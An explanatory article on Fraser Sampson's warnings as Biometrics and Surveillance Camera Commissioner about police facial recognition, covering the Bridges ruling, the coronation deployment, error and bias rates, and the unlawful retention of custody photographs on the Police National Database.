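# Fraser Sampson's warnings on police facial recognition as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner

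## The Commissioner's office, the technology and the law

Fraser Sampson was the first Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, serving from March 2021 to October 2023. He oversaw police biometrics and public cameras in England and Wales, and some biometrics across the whole United Kingdom. Biometrics are measurements of the body or behaviour that can identify a person, such as a fingerprint, a DNA profile or the geometry of a face. The most contentious part of his field was facial recognition, software that estimates whether two pictures show the same person. Sampson supported police use of it and opposed a ban, but he warned that the rules were incomplete, that police still held millions of photographs they had no right to keep, and that artificial intelligence had turned scattered cameras into a means of mass surveillance. The disputes that followed were about scanning crowds,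 searching stored photographs of arrested people, and whether existing law was enough to govern either practice.

### Sampson and his powers

Sampson joined West Yorkshire Police when he left school, later served with the British Transport Police, and then became a solicitor specialising in policing law. He managed the Blackstone's manuals that officers study for promotion exams, was chief executive to West Yorkshire's elected police and crime commissioner, and earned a doctorate in digital accountability in law enforcement.

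On 1 March 2021 Sampson took over two posts that Parliament had created in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. The Biometrics Commissioner oversaw DNA and fingerprints, and the Surveillance Camera Commissioner oversaw cameras. Facial recognition overlapped both remits because it uses cameras to take a biometric measurement, and in *Appointment of Professor Fraser Sampson* (2021) Sampson gave that overlap as the reason for appointing one person to both posts. The legal duties stayed separate. His biometrics role covered the UK, though Scotland has its own commissioner for ordinary police biometrics, while his camera role covered only England and Wales.

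His strongest power concerned national security. To keep the DNA profile or fingerprints of an unconvicted person considered a national security threat, a chief officer must make a formal determination that keeping them is necessary and proportionate. The person never learns of the determination, but the Commissioner reviews every one and can order the police to destroy the material. Between January 2021 and March 2022, Sampson supported 927 determinations, challenged or queried 226 and ordered destruction in three cases, according to his office's *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2023).

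He also decided applications under section 63G of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. These concerned people with no previous convictions whom the police had arrested for a serious offence, such as sexual assault or robbery, but had not charged. If he agreed, the force could keep the person's DNA profile and fingerprints for three years from the day it took them. By the end of June 2022 he had decided 156 applications and approved 127.

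Neither power applied to photographs. For cameras and face images, Sampson could review what the police did, advise them and ministers, and publish reports. He visited forces and asked how they stored custody images, the photographs police take of people they have arrested, but he could not order a force to delete one. He had seven staff, all supplied by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

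In February 2023 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of Parliament, asked Sampson whether this was enough. Beyond the national security cases, he answered, "I just have my voice" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He thought it might help if the people he questioned knew that there was an "or else", and added, "At the moment, they know there is not." He said the police had so far answered his questions about biometrics, though surveillance cameras were "a different situation". His warnings about facial recognition were therefore advice that chief constables could decline to follow.

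The office survived a government plan to abolish it. In *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation*, William Webster (2026), who held the office in February 2026, was still asking for "a meaningful regulatory regime".

### How the software recognises a face

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. The Court of Appeal described how one force's system worked in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Officers first assemble the watchlist, mostly from custody images, and the software converts each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the features of the face. Cameras on a van or a pole then film the street. The software finds and isolates each face in the footage, makes a template of it, and scores its similarity to each template on the watchlist.

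If a score passes a preset threshold, the system raises an alert and an officer compares the two pictures. If the officer thinks they show the same person, colleagues nearby may stop, question and perhaps arrest that person. If the software finds no match, it immediately deletes the face image and the template, although South Wales Police kept the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

South Wales Police's system could scan 50 faces a second, and its watchlists held between 400 and 800 people. Over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police.

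A similarity score is an estimate. Photos of the same person differ with light, angle and age, and strangers can look alike, so some pairs of strangers score higher than some pairs of photos of the same person. A lower threshold for a match catches more of the people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers. The manufacturer usually suggests a threshold, but most systems let the user change it, so a claim about accuracy means little without the threshold used.

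Police and campaigners can quote very different error rates for the same use of facial recognition and both be correct, because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. South Wales Police's own procedure set a ceiling of one false alert in 1,000. Suppose 10,000 people walk past, five of them are on the watchlist, and the software spots all five. At the force's ceiling, it would also flag about ten people who are not on it. Two-thirds of the alerts would then be wrong, even though the software had misidentified only about one passer-by in 1,000.

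The early trial did produce proportions like these. A South Wales officer, Dominic Edgell, reviewed deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018 and counted 290 alerts, of which 82 were right and 208 wrong. For women, 82% of alerts were wrong, compared with 66% for men. A number of the false alerts for women came from two people whose features were so generic that the software kept matching others to them. Performance has changed since then. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of Facial Recognition* (October 2023) reported no false alerts in live use so far that year.

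Retrospective facial recognition starts with a stored picture, such as a still from a shop's CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. The software makes a template of the face and compares it with a database of photographs. It returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, and a trained operator compares the faces by eye. According to the Home Office, an investigating officer then checks the operator's match and looks for other evidence. Every force can run these searches on the Police National Database, the shared UK police intelligence database, which holds custody images.

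If a retrospective search has no minimum score, the software will produce candidates even when the person in the picture is not in the database, and the operator has to be willing to reject the entire list. If the minimum is too high, the right person may never appear on it. A live deployment scans everyone who walks past the camera, whereas a retrospective search covers everyone whose photograph the police have kept, including people they arrested years ago and never charged.

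### What the law covered

The law that Sampson inherited treated facial images differently from fingerprints. Statute sets out when the police may keep DNA and fingerprints, and for how long. For example, they must normally destroy a physical DNA sample within six months, once a laboratory has derived a profile from it. No equivalent statute covers custody images. The police use their general powers to photograph everyone they arrest, and national guidance on police records and a 2012 court ruling against keeping pictures of people with no conviction govern what they do with the images. Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that "biometrics" in policing law meant only fingerprints and DNA. Scotland's definition includes facial images.

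The Home Secretary first issued the Surveillance Camera Code, a code of practice for camera systems, in 2013 under the Protection of Freedoms Act. Its twelve principles require, among other things, that a camera system have a specified purpose and meet a pressing need. Under the original version, the use of facial recognition was to be clearly justified and properly validated, with a human involved before any decision that harms someone.

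The Code binds only the police and local councils in England and Wales, who need only "have regard" to it. Breaking it is not an offence and does not by itself give anyone grounds to sue, though a court may consider a failure to have regard to it in other proceedings. The Code is voluntary for shops, railway companies and government departments. Marks & Spencer adopted it, but the Commissioner noted that the government had not, despite having written it.

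More general laws also applied. The Human Rights Act protects private life, the Equality Act requires public bodies to consider discrimination, and the Data Protection Act 2018 allows the police to process biometric data for identification only where "strictly necessary". A separate regulator, the Information Commissioner, can enforce the data protection rules. The Home Office has since described oversight of the field as a "patchwork" in the *Options assessment* accompanying its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025).

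### The Bridges case

The main question in the case of Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was whether these laws gave police a sufficient basis for scanning crowds. On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police parked a camera van on a busy shopping street in the city. Its watchlists contained one person suspected of a serious crime, 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 other suspects. The system found ten possible matches that day, eight of them correct, and police made two arrests. Bridges was a few feet from the van and saw no warning signs. In March 2018 he came within range of the cameras again while protesting outside a defence exhibition. He was not on any watchlist. He sued with the support of the campaign group Liberty, lost in the Divisional Court in 2019, and won on three of his five grounds in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. The barrister Hugh Tomlinson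 (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, called the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

The central finding concerned discretion. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the state may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", which means under published rules that let people foresee how officials will use their powers. The police argued that scanning faces was much like taking photographs or running CCTV. The judges disagreed, because the technology was new and automatically captured sensitive data from large numbers of people whom nobody suspected. However, they thought facial recognition was less intrusive than storing an innocent person's DNA indefinitely.

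They held that, for something between those extremes, the existing rules left individual officers too much choice about whom to look for and where. One watchlist category covered "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone who interested the police. The force's policies did not limit where it could set up its cameras, or even require it to have reason to think that someone on the watchlist would be there.

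The judges also found the force's data protection assessment defective, because it assumed that Article 8 had not been infringed. They held that the force had breached its equality duty by never checking for itself whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality, but the judges held that this did not excuse a public body from its duty to find out. Edgell's figures could not show whether the software was biased. He had recorded the sex and ethnicity of people who triggered alerts, but the system had deleted the data of everyone else it scanned, so nobody knew the make-up of that group.

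The court did not find that the software was biased, however, and it did not forbid the police to use it. Both sides accepted that the police had the power to deploy it. Bridges also lost his argument that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges said that the effect on him was negligible and carried no more weight because thousands of others had experienced the same thing: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." But they noted that Bridges had complained of two particular deployments, and that in a challenge to a general policy it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone. His remaining ground, about a policy document required by the 2018 Act, failed largely because both deployments took place before that Act came into force.

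The judgment did not require a new Act of Parliament. The judges said that published local policies or an amended Surveillance Camera Code could supply the missing rules. South Wales Police did not seek to appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors Press Summary* (2020). The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, later issued national guidance on whom forces may look for and in what circumstances. The Home Office also added paragraphs on the judgment to the Code, and the amended version took effect in January 2022. All of this concerned live scanning, and the case did not test the searching of stored photographs.

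People have interpreted the ruling differently ever since. In its 2023 factsheet, the Home Office answered "No" to the question of whether the courts had found police use unlawful, and said the judges had found that "a legal framework" existed. The judges had found this, but they had also called the framework insufficient. The Home Office's claim that the police had since changed their rules was better supported, and the later argument was about whether those changes went far enough.

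Sampson, who took office less than seven months after the judgment, wanted the police to use facial recognition under clearer and fuller rules. The police and the Home Office wanted to use it more widely, and in 2023 the Home Office maintained that a "comprehensive legal framework" already governed it. Civil liberties groups wanted the police to stop using it on the streets, or at least to suspend its use. Liberty had backed Bridges, and Biometric Update reported in *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* that the director of Big Brother Watch argued that if the government were serious about its 2025 consultation, it would halt police use until the outcome.

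## Scanning crowds: live facial recognition and the 2023 coronation

### The arguments over scanning

In May 2021, two months after taking office, Sampson told the Financial Times that police use of artificial intelligence was "inevitable" and "increasingly necessary". The European Commission had just drafted rules that might have led some places to ban police facial recognition while others allowed it, and he opposed such bans. Biometric Update's *UK Commissioner defends face biometrics use by police as practical necessity* reports that he wanted "discretion for decision makers" and a framework that let the police "reasonably use all means available to discharge their statutory duty".

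This was an awkward request nine months after the Bridges judgment, in which the Court of Appeal found that officers had too much discretion. The two positions are compatible if published rules set who may go on a watchlist and what justifies a deployment, and chief officers then decide whether to use the technology at all. Sampson's later statements fit that reading. He favoured principles over a rigid statute because he expected new kinds of surveillance that a detailed law would not cover.

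Sampson began his argument for police use of facial recognition with human rights law, which campaigners usually cite against it. Article 3 of the European Convention forbids inhuman or degrading treatment and obliges the state to protect people from it. Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that as the tools improved, the public would expect the police to explain why they had not used one that could have protected somebody. He had in mind the DSD case, in which two women attacked by the taxi driver John Worboys successfully sued the Metropolitan Police over its failed investigation. Sampson accepted the saying that being able to do something does not mean you should, but said that for the police, "just because you can, it might mean that you should, actually".

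He also compared facial recognition with Taser, the electric stun weapon. He said that twenty years earlier most people would have expected Taser to raise more serious human rights concerns than cameras, but the police had introduced it in a way that led people to see it as helpful. He wanted the same care with surveillance, including a willingness to abandon it, and warned that "just because it does not hurt does not mean it is not harmful". The comparison works better for how the technologies were introduced than for their scale, because an officer fires a Taser at one person while a camera van scans everyone who walks past.

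Sampson predicted that the public would support using the cameras to find vulnerable missing people more readily than using them to catch suspects. The police have mostly used them to catch suspects. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of the force's live deployments, lists "missing person hotspots" as a permitted purpose, but the force logged every deployment up to mid-October as either a crime hotspot or an event.

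Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, defended live facial recognition to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The Met, London's main police force, had used it to arrest an escaped prisoner, as well as people for grievous bodily harm and conspiracy to supply class A drugs. She said they would otherwise still have been at large. Without the software, she argued, an officer at a railway station would have to remember ten photographs from a briefing and pick faces out of the crowd by instinct.

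Chiswick also described the safeguards. The system deletes unmatched faces and pixelates them on the screen, so the officers in the van never see them. The force deletes each watchlist within 24 hours of the deployment, and an officer who receives an alert may decide to do nothing. As independent support, she cited accuracy tests that the force had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, a government-funded measurement institute.

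The MP Graham Stringer asked whether the Met could show that it was making more arrests and winning more convictions than it would have without the cameras. Chiswick had a count of arrests but no such comparison, and said the force was still working on how to evaluate the benefits. Sampson's argument has the same gap, since police have a duty to use a tool only if it protects people better than the alternatives.

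Big Brother Watch (2023), which wants a ban, objected to the check itself. Its legal and policy officer, Madeleine Stone, said live facial recognition turned the public into "walking ID cards" and treated innocent people "like suspects in a lineup". People walking down a British street do not normally have to prove their identity to the police. With live facial recognition, police check everyone who passes the camera against a list without asking them, and deleting the result a moment later does not undo the check.

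Opting out is not always easy. The MP Dawn Butler told Chiswick about a man who was fined £90 after covering his face near a Met deployment. Chiswick replied that the force puts signs ahead of the cameras and that many people had turned round without trouble.

Live facial recognition may deter people from protesting even when the software makes no mistakes, because someone deciding whether to join a demonstration cannot see the watchlist or confirm that the police have deleted their facial data. Stringer asked whether any outside body audited the deletion. Chiswick said anyone was welcome to come and look, and when he pressed her, she cited the National Physical Laboratory's work, which had tested accuracy and bias. Sampson shared some of this concern. When a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him whether British surveillance struck the right balance with free expression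 and assembly, he said he was not sure anyone could demonstrate that it did.

### The coronation deployment

King Charles III was crowned in London on 6 May 2023. The Public Order Act 2023 had received royal assent four days earlier and came into force at midnight, as police chiefs told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Policing of public protest* (2023). The Act made it an offence to carry equipment for "locking on", the protest tactic of fastening oneself to a person or object. On 3 May, Big Brother Watch called on the Home Secretary to ban live facial recognition after reports that the Metropolitan Police was considering it for the ceremony. The next day, the Met confirmed on Twitter that it would use the technology.

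The force sent out three camera vans. Their watchlist held just over 10,000 people, compared with the usual 8,000 or 9,000. Chiswick said the list was compiled specifically for the event and contained "some fixated individuals", people with an obsessive interest in the royal family or other public figures, whom the police expected to attend and possibly do harm.

The Metropolitan Police has said little about who else was on the list. When asked how many were known protesters, it replied that it held no information. It also refused to say how many people it had listed for each reason, saying this was personal data, although a count by category from a list of 10,000 would rarely identify anyone.

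The system raised two alerts, both correct, and police arrested both people. Matt Twist, the Met's assistant commissioner for operations, told the Home Affairs Committee that one had allegedly breached a court order imposed after a rape. Officers arrested the other for going equipped to steal.

These were a small part of the weekend's policing. The Met made 64 arrests in all, and Twist linked 52 of them to activists or possible direct action. They included six people from Republic, a group that campaigns to abolish the monarchy. Officers had found luggage straps in the group's van and suspected they meant to lock on, while the campaigners said the straps were for securing placards. The police took no further action against them, and Twist said the force regretted that the six had missed their chance to protest. He did not connect any of the protest arrests with facial recognition.

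People who wanted to protest faced a new criminal offence and live facial recognition cameras in the same week. In Byline Times' *Revealed* (2023), Emmanuelle Andrews of Liberty called the deployment "extremely worrying" and said that using the technology on protesters would make it harder for people to stand up for their beliefs. The Met told the newspaper that it had never openly used live facial recognition to police lawful protest, but could use it if intelligence suggested that people with a history of criminal activity would attend.

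In his annual report for 2021–22, Sampson had proposed judging live deployments by the number of arrests and the seriousness of the offences, relative to the number of faces scanned. The number scanned at the coronation is hard to establish. When asked how many images it had captured, the Metropolitan Police replied in *Freedom of information request reference no: 01.FOI.23.030269* that it held no such number, because the system processes a video stream. It referred the requester to its public log for an estimate of how many people had walked past. It also refused to confirm or deny whether anyone had used facial recognition covertly that day.

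Byline Times obtained figures showing that police scanned an estimated 247,764 faces in 13 deployments in 2023 up to the autumn, including the coronation, and made 12 arrests, or one for about every 20,600 faces. Two of the arrests came from the coronation. Chiswick told MPs in late May that the year's first six deployments had led to only two arrests, so the coronation arrests were the only ones up to then.

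By Sampson's measure, this is a poor result. Police would have had good reason to look for the first suspect anywhere, but going equipped to steal is a weak justification for scanning a crowd at a national ceremony, and Twist described neither suspect as a threat to the event. Chiswick said the cameras also deterred people, which was why the force had publicised them in advance. Deterrence would not show up in an arrest count, but when Byline Times asked whether the Met had credible intelligence of any offence the cameras had deterred, the force replied with its policy on protests and gave no example.

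Sampson published his own assessment on 17 May in *The Commissioner discusses the new era for live facial recognition* (2023). He called the coronation the largest public deployment of AI-driven policing technology in British history and "possibly even in world history". He did not criticise the Met for it. He wrote that it was for Parliament to decide whether facial recognition should become a cornerstone of policing, and for the courts to rule when someone challenged its use. He said his job was to see that the police followed the few rules that existed, and to point out that oversight was "incomplete, inconsistent and incoherent".

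Sampson considered a general ban unrealistic, because "that ship sailed some time ago", and also wrong. He wrote that some victims and their families would not forgive the country for refusing a tool that might have changed what happened to them, and that banning the technology in every case was "inviting operational disaster". He wanted the debate to move on to how the police could use it well, under sensible rules agreed by Parliament. He found it odd that the government was then scrapping the Surveillance Camera Code, the only legal instrument that dealt directly with live facial recognition, without replacing it.

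### How often the software is wrong

The National Physical Laboratory published its tests of the Met's software, made by the Japanese company NEC, in 2023. At the default threshold of 0.6, the laboratory found about one false alert for every 6,000 people scanned, with a watchlist of the size the Met used, according to Biometric Update. It found none at 0.64.

At that rate, the coronation cameras would have produced about ten false alerts for every 60,000 people who walked past, and the 247,764 faces scanned in 2023 would have produced about 41. The Met reported none at the coronation, and Byline Times found none in the force's data for the year. Luck cannot plausibly explain this, because if the vans had used a threshold of 0.6 and scanned even 30,000 people, the chance of no false alerts would have been below 1%. Likely reasons include a stricter threshold and better software. Biometric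 Update reported that Chiswick told a parliamentary inquiry that false alerts had "gone right down" by the supplier's third update.

The threshold a police force chooses also affects how fair the software is. At 0.58 and 0.56, the software wrongly matched black people more often than others. Tony Mansfield, who led the tests, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that he believed the Met did not use settings that low. In the live tests, the system recognised about 90% of the people it was supposed to find. It did best with Asian women and worst with black women, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

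In May 2023, Big Brother Watch said that 86% of the Met's alerts had been wrong and objected that the force divided its errors by the number of faces scanned instead of the number of alerts. It gave the example of Oxford Circus in February 2020, where the cameras scanned 8,600 faces and produced seven false alerts and one true one. That is an error for fewer than one in 1,000 faces scanned, but seven of the eight alerts were wrong, which is the more relevant figure for anyone an officer might stop.

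The Met has since improved greatly on this measure too. Between 6 January and 16 October 2026 it ran every deployment at a threshold of 0.64. Its log adds up to about 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts, of which the force confirmed 17, or about 0.6%, as false. The claim that most alerts are wrong was fair in 2020 but is no longer true of the Met. At the laboratory's rate for a threshold of 0.6, the same crowds would have set off more than 760 false alerts. The log does not record how many wanted people walked past undetected, which a high threshold makes more likely.

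It is less clear whether the remaining errors fall evenly across racial groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that the Met counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, and that eight of the ten people were black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

That depends on the ethnicity of the people who walked past the cameras. If half were black, eight or more out of ten would be black by chance about one time in 18; if a third were, about one time in 300. The force has no direct count of the crowd's ethnicity, the same gap that the Court of Appeal found in Bridges.

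### From vans to fixed cameras

The Met scanned 4.6 million faces in just over nine months of 2026, more than 18 times the 2023 total that Byline Times obtained. Deployments rose from 13 to about 295. Watchlists had roughly doubled, to around 18,000 people, most of whose pictures were custody images, according to Paul Sandle. Over the August bank holiday weekend, when the Notting Hill Carnival takes place, cameras at four sites around the area scanned about 293,000 faces. That was more than the Met had scanned in all its 2023 deployments, including the one at the coronation, which Sampson had thought might be a world record.

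Arrests per face scanned have risen too. The Met made about 1,500 arrests from the 2026 deployments, or one for every 3,100 faces, and the bank holiday weekend alone led to 129. By the first part of Sampson's yardstick, this is far better than the coronation. The log does not give the offences, so nobody can use it to apply the second part. The force publicises individual cases, such as a sex offender whom officers found with a six-year-old girl after an alert, but these do not show what the typical arrest was for.

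In May 2023 Computer Weekly reported a likely push to extend facial recognition beyond vans to the video cameras that officers wear on their uniforms. Chiswick had told MPs that the police choose a place for a stated reason, put up signs and scan a short stretch of road. Those safeguards would be harder to apply to officers on patrol, who cannot put up a sign ahead of every street.

After a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Met announced in June 2026 that it would attach fixed live facial recognition cameras to lampposts and similar structures in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, according to Police Professional's *MPS plans static LFR rollout in the West End* (2026). Karen Yeung, a professor of law and informatics at Birmingham, had earlier warned Parliament that the technology is easy to scale up once the infrastructure exists.

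The Met made its announcement two months after winning a case in the High Court. Shaun Thompson was on his way home from work in February 2024 when a camera outside London Bridge station wrongly matched him to someone on the watchlist. Officers told him he was a wanted man and asked for his fingerprints, which he refused to give. Noah Vickers reports in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* that they let him go after about 30 minutes, when he showed them a photo of his passport.

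The Metropolitan Police say such stops are now rare and short. By their count, the system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. Thompson's stop shows that when officers trust the match over the person in front of them, the identity check that Big Brother Watch objects to can become a literal one, in which an innocent person has to prove who they are.

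Thompson sued with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. On 21 April 2026 the High Court ruled the Met's deployment policy lawful. After South Wales Police's defeat in Bridges, the Met's win supports the Home Office's view that a force can meet the legal standard with rules it has written itself. But the ruling concerned one force's policy and did not settle whether other forces' policies are good enough, or whether the police should write the rules, which Sampson had said was a question for Parliament.

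## Custody photographs and searches of the Police National Database

Sampson was more enthusiastic about searching recorded footage than about scanning crowds. In February 2023 he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that software able to find faces in large amounts of CCTV after a crime was "a game changer for policing", though he disliked the phrase. The police would be investigating offences they knew had happened, using cameras installed for that purpose. He thought forces had only just started doing this and should do much more of it. However, he expected that a force with new software but no more investigators than in the days of video tape would collect names faster than it could follow them up.

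Sampson objected to the photographs the police were searching, which were custody images on the Police National Database. He believed that several million of them showed people who had never been convicted, and that the police should have deleted those images years before.

### The case of RMC and FJ

The legal basis for his objection was the High Court's ruling in *R (RMC and FJ) v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2012). The Metropolitan Police had arrested and photographed both claimants but never charged them. A police community support officer stopped RMC, a middle-aged woman of good character, for cycling on the pavement in April 2007, and police arrested her on suspicion of assaulting the officer. Prosecutors dropped the matter within two weeks. Her solicitors asked the force to destroy her photographs in September 2009, but because of what the force called an oversight, the officer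 responsible did not consider the request until March 2012, two weeks before the hearing. FJ was 12 when police arrested him on suspicion of raping his second cousin, and within three months they decided to take no further action.

Neither claimant disputed that the Police and Criminal Evidence Act allowed the police to take and keep the photographs. They argued that keeping them after the cases had ended breached their right to private life under Article 8. The Met's policy followed national guidance on police records, which set a minimum retention period of six years, with any further time depending on the alleged offence. RMC's photographs were due for review after ten years, and the police could keep FJ's until he was 100.

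The force relied on older European decisions that keeping an arrest photograph did not interfere with private life. Lord Justice Richards thought a later ruling, *S and Marper*, had overtaken them. In that case the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping the fingerprints of unconvicted people did interfere with private life, and it compared fingerprints to photographs and voice samples because all three carry features that identify a person. Richards reasoned that if keeping fingerprints was an interference, it was difficult to see how keeping photographs was not.

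The police therefore had to justify the interference. They said it was very slight and that the pictures were useful for confirming identities, briefing patrols and investigating claims that officers had assaulted someone in custody. The judges accepted that the police could use fixed retention periods rather than decide each case individually. However, the guidance did not adequately distinguish convicted people from those who were never charged or were acquitted, allowed very long and possibly indefinite retention, and took too little account of the harm to children. The officer defending the Met's decisions had pointed out that both allegations remained on record as crimes and that each claimant was the only suspect. The judges thought this reinforced the concern that the police were not treating unconvicted people as innocent.

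The court declared the Met's policy on custody photographs unlawful. It did not order the force to destroy the pictures, because it wanted to allow time for a new policy under which the police could reassess them. Richards wrote that this time "is to be measured in months, not years". The court also refused FJ's request to remove the rape arrest from his entry on the Police National Computer. Richards thought that an incomplete history could mislead officers who dealt with a similar allegation later.

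Sampson told the committee that the judge had said, in effect, "You need to get rid of these." This overstated the judgment, which left open the possibility that a fairer policy would let the police keep some pictures of unconvicted people. His point about the delay was better supported, since he was speaking more than ten years after the ruling.

### Deletion on request

The Home Office responded to the judgment in 2017, nearly five years later, with a review of custody images. The review let people without a conviction apply to have their photographs deleted, and forces were normally expected to agree. Paul Wiles, then the Biometrics Commissioner, objected that the police should delete these photographs by default, without waiting for a request.

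The review drew the distinction between convicted and unconvicted people that the High Court had found missing, but only for those who applied for deletion. The police would treat everyone else's photographs much as before. By contrast, the police must destroy an unconvicted person's DNA and fingerprint records unless a specific rule allows otherwise.

Sampson found in his inspections that 11 of 17 forces did not proactively review and delete custody images. He estimated that the police held "well over" 3 million images of people with no conviction, and told the committee, more loosely, that the number was "probably several million".

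Sampson told the committee that his office had met a "non-deletion culture" on every visit to every force. Officers behaved almost as if there were three categories of record, "deleted, retained, and not deleted". He would reply that a force that had not deleted a record had retained it, and needed a legal power and a lawful purpose to do so. His inspection figures suggest that practice varied more than this, since only 11 of the 17 forces failed to review and delete pictures. But even a minority of forces that never review their pictures can leave a great many on a shared national database.

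Under the 2017 policy, people released from custody have to ask for their photographs to be deleted. Some forces in Yorkshire and the Humber gave people an information pack explaining that they could do this if the case went no further, but most of the forces Sampson visited only referred people to a website. He pointed out that someone coming out of custody usually has other things to think about. They also have to believe that the police will take the request seriously, and he said some groups might have less confidence in that than others. If he was right, a system that relies on requests would tend to retain the pictures of the people who trust the police least.

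The police could also use the photographs without the person ever finding out. Sampson mentioned video identity parades, in which a witness looks at recorded images of a suspect and several other people. Someone released without charge might appear in one, and nobody would have a way to tell them.

### Why the police kept the photographs

According to Sampson, the police and the Home Office explained that the database could not delete images in bulk. He accepted that this was a real technical problem, but said it was "of the country's and the police's making" and that the people in the photographs should not bear the consequences.

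He supported this with the case of John Catt, a peace campaigner in his nineties with no criminal record. The police had logged Catt's attendance at protests on a database of domestic extremism. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping the entries had breached his right to private life. The judges rejected the government's argument that the entries were hard to remove, saying that a state cannot build a database that is difficult to edit and then use that difficulty to justify not deleting information.

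Catt's records concerned political activity, which the court thought needed special protection, so the case does not show that keeping every custody image is unlawful. It does rebut the argument that the lack of bulk-deletion software justifies keeping the images. The lack of such a tool could explain a delay while the police built one or worked through the pictures by hand, but it is a poor explanation for more than a decade of inaction. It also does not explain why 11 forces were not reviewing their images, since a force can decide which pictures to delete without a bulk-deletion tool.

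Sampson also pointed to the Police Service of Northern Ireland, which he said "does not have this problem". Its systems linked case outcomes more clearly to the records, and people could get their photographs deleted. He acknowledged that it was a single force, while the database serves dozens of forces across England and Wales, each with its own records. If he was right about the position in 2023, the Northern Irish police had fixed the problem since 2010, when a court in Belfast considered the case of a 14-year-old boy whom police had arrested for burglary and never prosecuted. They planned to keep his photograph for at least seven years. The judges were bound by an earlier ruling that this did not interfere with private life, but said that if it did, the policy was "plainly disproportionate".

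The police had a better argument than the one about software, which was that a photograph deleted today might have identified a rapist or murderer years later, and the public would then ask why they had destroyed it. Sampson had some sympathy with this. He said that keeping certain records for 20 or 30 years had spared the police some difficult explanations, and he understood why an officer would worry about deleting the one picture in 3 million that turned out to matter. Because no statute required the officer to delete it, keeping it was safer for the officer's career.

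The MP Caroline Johnson asked Sampson how often a record that the police should have deleted had helped to solve or prevent a crime. He knew of no research on this. The closest comparison was the section 63G scheme for DNA and fingerprints, but he said that even there, very little information existed about whether the records had helped with later cases.

A photograph of any adult might one day solve a crime, so that possibility alone does not justify keeping pictures of people who were arrested and released. The police need some reason to think these people are more likely than others to offend. Liberty told the High Court in 2012 that nobody had put forward evidence of this. The police could now begin to test it by recording how many successful searches depend on a picture of someone with no conviction. If the number is substantial, Parliament could let the police keep photographs for a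 limited period after an arrest for a serious offence, as it already does with DNA.

### More searches and more reasons to search

The unlawful retention of custody photographs mattered less when the police seldom searched them by face. They ran 3,360 such searches in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and about 85,000 in 2022. By December 2025 they were running more than 25,000 a month, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*, a summary of Home Office guidance by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. That is equivalent to more than 300,000 a year.

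The police now compare the face of an unconvicted person whose picture is still on the database with the faces of people they are looking for far more often. If each search covers every image, the software compared that person's face about nine times a day in 2014 and more than 800 times a day by late 2025. Nearly all of these comparisons come to nothing and the person never hears of them, but each one could produce a false match, which deleting the picture would have prevented. Age also offers less protection than it once did. When Lord Dholakia suggested to Sampson that the police should stop keeping pictures once faces have changed, Sampson replied that some suppliers claim their software can age a face automatically.

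Sampson also worried about whom the police might look for. The College of Policing's guidance on live facial recognition referred to finding "potential witnesses". "I do not know what a potential witness is," he told the committee. "I think it is a member of the public." The police may have good reasons to trace a witness, for example someone who saw a murder and left before officers arrived. But the phrase could cover anyone who might have been near an incident. The police need a photograph to look for someone by face, and custody images are their largest ready supply, so a person they once arrested and released is easier to put on a watchlist as a witness than a neighbour they never arrested.

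### How often the database search is wrong, and for whom

In December 2025 the Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the algorithm that searches the database. The laboratory measured how often the software returned a candidate when the person in the picture was not in the database. At one of the lower thresholds, it did so in 0.04% of searches using pictures of white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. The rate was 0.4% for black men and 9.9% for black women. Biometric Update complained that the Home Office had placed the bias reports deep in its facial recognition plan.

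In 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, those rates would produce a false candidate about four times if the people were white and about 550 times if they were black. An operator and then an investigating officer should reject a bad match, so these are not rates of wrongful arrest. The rates are also specific to the threshold. But the gap is much wider than the small differences that the same laboratory found in the Met's live system at its normal settings.

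The police had known about the problem for more than a year. Liberty Investigates, a newsroom linked to the campaign group, reported that month that police chiefs had raised the threshold in 2024 to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision within weeks because forces complained of losing leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%.

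Some of the matches lost in that fall would have been wrong, which was the reason for raising the threshold. A count of possible matches does not separate these from the ones that identified an offender, so the fall does not show that the police lost three-quarters of their useful leads. Still, the forces had to choose between missing some suspects and wrongly flagging more people, and those wrongly flagged would more often be black or Asian. Westminster Brief's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) records that a member of the House of Lords pressed the government on 9 December to accept that the algorithm had been biased by race and against women.

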